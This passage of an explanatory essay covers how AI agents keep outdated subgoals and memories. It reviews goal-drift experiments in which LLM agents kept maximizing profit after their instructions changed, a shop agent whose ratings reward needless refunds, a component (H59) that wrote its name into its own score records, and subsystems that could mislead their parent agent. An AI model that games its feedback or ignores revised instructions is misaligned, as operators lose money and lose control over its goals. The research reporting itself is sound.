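If the scaffold had stored why the shop was giving refunds, it could withdraw the rule when the reason disappeared. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that records how memories depend on one another. When new evidence undermines one memory, the program re-evaluates those that depend on it, such as old restaurant suggestions after a user moves to another city. In the shop, the refund rule would depend on the notice about faulty kettles, so cancelling the notice would trigger a review of the rule. This adds the link between a goal and its parent that NARS leaves out, but the program has to record the links and follow them after each change.

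But labeling a memory as outdated may not stop a model from relying on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicted something in memory. Models sometimes recognized that a memory was outdated but still failed to act on the new information, especially when a question assumed the old information was true. They also had particular difficulty when one change should have invalidated several other memories. So it is probably safer for the scaffold to withhold an invalid memory than to show it with a warning.

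Another approach is to retest old memories. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) describes a program that treats each memory as a hypothesis about what an action will lead to. If the results keep differing from what the memory predicts, the program repeats the action several times and replaces the old record with the new results. If it can't repeat the action, it stops using the memory and waits for a similar situation to come up. Yin and Du report that this often took agents from near failure to high success after their surroundings changed, including when different actions began to earn reward.

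Testing can take many trials when results vary. For an action that either succeeds or fails, their formula requires 220 trials to estimate the chance of success to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Far fewer are needed in a predictable setting. Most of the extra work comes just after a change, so the total is modest if changes are rare.

But this kind of re-testing would miss the refunds. Customers give five stars for a refund, just as the memory predicts, so nothing prompts a new test. The program would have to check refunds against something the shop cares about, such as whether it owed the money.

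### Returning to the assigned goal

An agent can also stick to an old goal within a single long job, without any stored scores. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* with a simulated investment fund. The agent's assigned goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a step towards that goal. It was then supposed to notice that the fund was large enough, sell the polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones.

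The researchers measured *goal drift* by how much the agent failed to invest in clean stocks after the switch and how many of its old stocks it failed to sell. All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its new investments in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and only occasionally kept some old stocks. The models were generally more likely to keep old stocks than to make the wrong new investments.

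Past usefulness doesn't seem to be the cause of this apparent displacement. In another experiment, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had done in the first phase with random strings. The more random strings there were, the worse the agents did afterwards, even though the strings had never been useful. The agents appear to have imitated whatever pattern filled their recent context.

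When the researchers instead inserted a single long message of the same length that repeated one token, most models drifted much less. So distance from the original instruction probably wasn't the main problem either. Most correlations in the random-string experiment weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call its results only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with models released in 2025. Most drifted less than the earlier models, and hardly at all over 30 steps in which news stories and emails urged them to abandon their assigned goal of making a profit. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently corrected it.

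Menon and colleagues also tested whether models return to their assigned goal after pursuing a temporary one, this time with low emissions as the means and profit as the end. GPT-4o mini ran a first phase of 32 steps and 10 steps after the switch, then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the assigned goal within 10 more steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell what they already held. If a fund starts with 100 units in the old stocks and puts 10 new units a step into the right ones, half of its holdings are still in the old stocks after 10 steps.

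Most of the newer models recovered fully from a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put patients in order. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task left less room for confusion. How much drift a model inherits therefore depends heavily on the task.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran a model for 15 steps with the goal of profit, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. This helps to rule out forgetting, because the new instruction was in their input the whole time, unlike an instruction lost from a compressed cache. Claude usually switched when it reasoned before acting, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Because profit had been the assigned goal rather than a subgoal, the failures show that old behaviour can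 outlast a change of instruction, but they don't show that a subgoal became a goal in itself.

Stating the goal more forcefully takes almost no effort and helps in some of these cases. Arike and colleagues added a few sentences to the system prompt telling the agent that it had one and only one goal, which significantly reduced drift under pressure from emails and news. They used the same wording in the tests with a temporary goal, but most models still drifted. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when they specified in the prompt that the goal applied to existing stocks as well as new money. Some apparent drift may therefore come from unclear instructions. Neither group tested whether repeating the goal during the job would help.

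### Finding out why the refunds continue

Suppose the shop replaces all the faulty kettles and tells its agent that the special refunds are over, but the agent keeps giving them. Researchers could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | A change that should stop the refunds |
|---|---|
| The agent has lost the instruction | Repeat the instruction before every request |
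| It is imitating its recent work | Start a new conversation but keep the stored memories |
| Its old refunds have built up high scores | Keep the memories but reset their scores |
| The ratings reward the wrong thing | Score refunds by whether the shop owed them |

Better scoring would gradually correct both an outdated habit and one that was never useful, so the last change needs a comparison. A second agent could start work after the faulty kettles were gone, with the same kind of customers and ratings. If it also learned to refund everyone, the ratings would be enough to explain the behaviour. If only the first agent did so, its earlier, justified refunds would have entrenched the habit. The run by Shao and colleagues suggests that the second agent might well learn it too, since a single high rating for an unreasonable refund was enough to change their agent's behaviour.

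## Allocation rules that provably limit entrenchment

The scaffolds above don't guarantee any limit on how long an outdated record can keep influencing an agent. Some simpler allocation rules have such guarantees. They also favour whatever has worked before, but mathematicians have proved limits on how much an old record can harm performance, so rewarding past success need not lead to lasting entrenchment. However, the proofs rely on assumptions about feedback that subgoals in real systems often violate.

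### Weights that shrink with each loss

Suppose a program listens to several *advisers*, which might be forecasting methods, rules or subgoals. After each round it learns every adviser's *loss*, from 0 for perfect advice to 1 for the worst. The *multiplicative weights* method keeps a weight for each adviser and updates it as follows:

*w* ← *w* × e^(−*η* × loss)

The learning rate *η* controls how fast the weights respond to losses. If *η* is 0.5, a loss of 1 removes about 39% of an adviser's weight. The program then relies on each adviser in proportion to its weight. Arora, Hazan and Kale show in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that algorithms in many fields use some version of this rule.

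The method avoids the lock-in of Pólya's urn because it scores every adviser in every round, including those whose advice it hardly uses. An adviser with an unlucky start can still build up a good record. With *N* advisers, *T* rounds and a well-chosen learning rate, the program's total loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most √(*T* ln *N*/2), or about 26 for two advisers and 2,000 rounds.

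But the best single adviser can be a poor standard of comparison. Suppose A has a loss of 0 and B a loss of 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds. With *η* at 0.5, A's weight is then e^500 times B's. If the two then swap losses, each round divides A's advantage by e^0.5, so B needs another 1,000 rounds to catch up, and the program follows A for nearly all of them. Its total loss over the 2,000 rounds is about 1,000, almost exactly what either adviser would have lost alone, so it keeps its guarantee despite following useless advice for about half the rounds.

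### Passing weight to the losing side

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this problem with a rule called *fixed share*. After the usual update, each adviser passes a fraction *α* of its weight to the others. With two advisers, the extra step for B is

B's weight ← (1 − *α*) × B's weight + *α* × A's weight

If *α* is 1%, B always has at least 1% of the total weight, however badly it has done. Starting from 1%, B would catch up with A in about nine rounds through its good results alone. In the example it takes only seven, because B's share never falls below 2.5% and the rule keeps moving weight from A to B. It would still take seven rounds if A had been ahead for a million.

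| Rule | Loss while A is better | Loss while B is better | Rounds until B overtakes or draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 1.6 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Fixed share, *α* = 1% | 27 | 32 | 7 |
| Fixed share, *α* = 0.05% | 3 | 14 | 13 |

The first column of losses shows the drawback of fixed share. While A is perfect, the program still gives B 2.5% of the weight, which adds about 25 to its loss over 1,000 rounds. A smaller *α* reduces this loss but delays the shift of weight to B. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes the extremes for a variant that shares weight among all the advisers, including the giver. This variant is the ordinary method when *α* is 0, and the record has no effect on its weights when *α* is 1.

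Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee compares the program with an ideal one that changes advisers *k* times, always at the best moment. For many common ways of measuring loss, the extra loss over *ℓ* rounds with *n* advisers grows at most in proportion to

*k* log *n* + *k* log(*ℓ*/*k*)

For one change between two advisers, this expression is 8.3 over 2,000 rounds and 15.2 over 2 million, so a thousand times as many rounds less than doubles it. To do this well, the program must set *α* close to the true rate of change, which it may not know in advance.

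Later researchers have tried to reduce the extra loss from fixed share. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) presents a version that keeps the loss before a change as close as possible to the ordinary method's. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) deals with programs that keep returning to the same few advisers. Such a program can give extra weight to advisers that did well earlier, so it finds them again quickly.

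### A market in beliefs

All these rules need a score for every adviser in every round, but the answers to some questions arrive much later or never. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers a program that has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the program's probability. *Traders* are small programs that buy and sell these shares, and they can profit from mistakes in the prices.

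Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $5, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys from then on. A trader *exploits* the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. A trader is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard.

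An outdated belief therefore can't last forever if an efficient trader could keep profiting from it at limited risk. In the limit, the prices also converge and become consistent with one another. If the digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

The algorithm behind the proof runs many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each extra dollar halves a copy's influence on prices, and a copy whose possible losses reach its budget never trades again. If a trader loses $9 before it starts to trade well, only the copies with budgets of $10 or more survive. Together they have 1/512 of the trader's original influence, so the trader can still recover, but slowly.

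The algorithm also limits what a successful trader can save. It sets prices so that all the traders together gain less than $1 over all time. The losing copies' combined losses, scaled by each copy's influence, can't exceed $2, so no copy's scaled winnings can exceed $3. A trader that has stopped being right can still lose its money slowly, but there is a limit to how much it has to lose. In the Hayek machine, an agent with large savings could go on overpaying for a long time.

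Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They proved that no program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of any given theorem. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on next, so it protects against outdated beliefs more directly than against outdated uses of computing time.

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

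Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. An agent faces one decision after another, picks an option each time and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For each decision, programs called *hypotheses* recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It counts as a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

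1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and its record must justify the rejections.

The record is the sum of (reward − promise) over all the tests. The agent's rejections of a hypothesis are justified only if this sum falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The agent can therefore keep ignoring a rival with a higher promise only if the total shortfall between the rival's promises and its rewards in tests keeps growing.

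Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. In one version, hypothesis *i* gets 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*.

Suppose A is first on the list and has correctly promised 0.9 in each of 1,000 rounds. Its bids and rewards have cancelled out, so it has only its allowance of about 7.5. Then its option starts to yield 0.4. A now loses 0.5 a round, and after 14 rounds it can no longer outbid B, the second hypothesis, which correctly promises 0.6. If A had promised only 0.8 during the first 1,000 rounds, it would have saved another 100 and stayed in control for about 270 rounds after the drop. After losing control, A can still use its allowance to win an occasional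 trial, so the agent would eventually notice if A's option became good again.

The theory's basic guarantee applies when, in every decision, an efficient hypothesis can identify both an amount *L* and an option that reliably gives a reward of at least *L*. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of *L*. This is because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of *L* never overestimates, so its record can't fall below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, and after that the agent's estimates are at least *L*. Because those estimates aren't too high on average, the agent's rewards must also be at least *L* on average. If the only options give rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, the share of rounds in which the agent chooses the worse one must approach zero.

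Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this protection generally requires the agent to have slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test it.

### Why rivals need fair tests

A simpler agent might follow whichever hypothesis has earned the most per trial. Oesterheld and colleagues show why this can fail with an agent that chooses a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above one half, or the largest if none is above one half. The first is never worse, but the agent might test it mainly on lists of low numbers. The first could then average 0.4 while the second averaged 0.6, even if the first would have averaged 0.9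 on the second one's lists.

An established subgoal can gain the same advantage if a system uses it for routine work and tries the alternatives only when the work is unusually hard. Its record will look better even if the alternatives would do both kinds of work better. Promises correct for this because the agent compares each result with what the hypothesis promised, and a hypothesis can promise 0.4 on a hard list and 0.9 on an easy one. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want their definition of rationality to depend on an agent's ability to randomize.

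Some tests are too dangerous to run. David Manheim gives an example in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant. A self-driving car may not know whether hitting pedestrians at 35 miles an hour would injure them or kill them, but it should not collect data to find out. An auction that grants a test to any hypothesis with a high enough bid needs a separate rule against such experiments.

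### How long the long run can be

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. With the same allowance formula, the tenth hypothesis on the list receives 0.075 in its first 1,000 rounds and would need about 6 × 10^25 rounds to save 0.6 from its allowance alone. If B keeps winning with bids of 0.6, the agent will in practice never try a much better option that only the tenth hypothesis recommends.

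A formula with larger allowances would shorten the wait, but the total allowance per round has to shrink towards zero on average, because this total limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards. As the allowance shrinks, a hypothesis with no savings has to wait longer for each new trial. Fixed share avoids this because it passes on the same fraction of weight in every round, however old the program is.

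Fixed share, though, requires feedback about advice that the program didn't follow. Suppose adviser A's loss stays at 0.5 a round, while adviser B's falls from 1 to 0. With full feedback, B's record starts to improve immediately. If the program sees only the results of the adviser it follows, and it follows B in 1% of rounds, it will wait 100 rounds on average for B's first good result. The theory of bounded inductive rationality uses only the rewards that the agent receives, so it doesn't need feedback about advice the agent didn't follow.

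The theory has a different difficulty with subgoals, because their reward usually comes later. It aims for the highest reward in the present decision, regardless of the effect on later ones. A robot that picks up a key gets no reward until it has opened the door and found the food, so a hypothesis that recommends fetching the key can't predict much reward for that decision. The designer could add a reward for fetching the key, but that would be local credit again, and the guarantee would then apply to collecting keys rather than finding food. Passing credit back from later steps, as the bucket brigade does, might help, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

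### When a part can influence its own score

These theorems also take the scores as given. In the online shop, if a hypothesis recommended refunding every customer and predicted five-star ratings, its predictions would nearly always be correct. The guarantee would therefore hold even while the shop lost money.

A policy can be worth keeping even if another option looks better in every single decision, because an option's value can depend on how likely the agent is to choose it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice in which the first option is worth 0.25 + *p*/2, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses the first option, and the second is always worth *p*/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first gets 0.75, and one that always chooses the second gets 0.25. But the first agent has a *regret* of 0.25, because the other option would have been worth that much more, while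 the second agent has none. A rule that minimizes regret would therefore choose the worse policy. A shop with generous refunds may be in a similar position, since refusing any one refund would save money, but customers come because it seldom refuses.

One way to stop a part from inflating its own score is to get the score from another source. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a proposal of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a corrupted situation can produce falsely high feedback about itself. In the *decoupled* version, feedback about each situation comes from other situations, which makes it possible to learn the right values even when some of the feedback is corrupt. A similar separation would have helped with H59, which wrote its name into the records that determined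 its score.

*Subsystem Alignment*, also a section of *Embedded Agency*, discusses how an agent should delegate a subgoal. An agent that builds houses may need a subsystem to design stairs. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this subsystem should care about stairs only in the context of houses, so that its subgoal "points back" to the main goal. But the subsystem can't take on the whole goal of building houses, because the agent delegated in order to work on a smaller problem. If the agent judges the subsystem by what the agent believes about the stairs, the subsystem could succeed either by designing good stairs or by misleading the agent.

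The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this assumes subsystems have long-term goals that they pursue as fully as possible. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or using only normal strategies. When Shah writes a post, he aims to write a good one and doesn't keep asking how it serves his other goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word. He suggests this might be because rechecking would be a new strategy for him, so he judges it by his overall goals, or because his aim includes a time limit.

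These limits would prevent different failures. Limiting the actions mainly prevents displacement, since a subsystem that can only draw stairs can't use the budget for the roof. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, argues that even a superhuman system could do little harm if its only output were a choice of which items to show a user. Allowing only normal strategies would block a drastic new way to get better stairs, but it wouldn't stop an outdated habit, which is by definition a normal strategy.

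A time limit is the most direct protection against entrenchment, because it ends the subgoal even if nobody notices that it no longer serves its purpose. The shop could let its special refunds for kettles expire after 30 days unless the manager renewed them. That would limit the waste to a month at a time, provided the manager checked whether kettles were still faulty. If the agent renewed the refunds itself whenever ratings were high, they would never expire.
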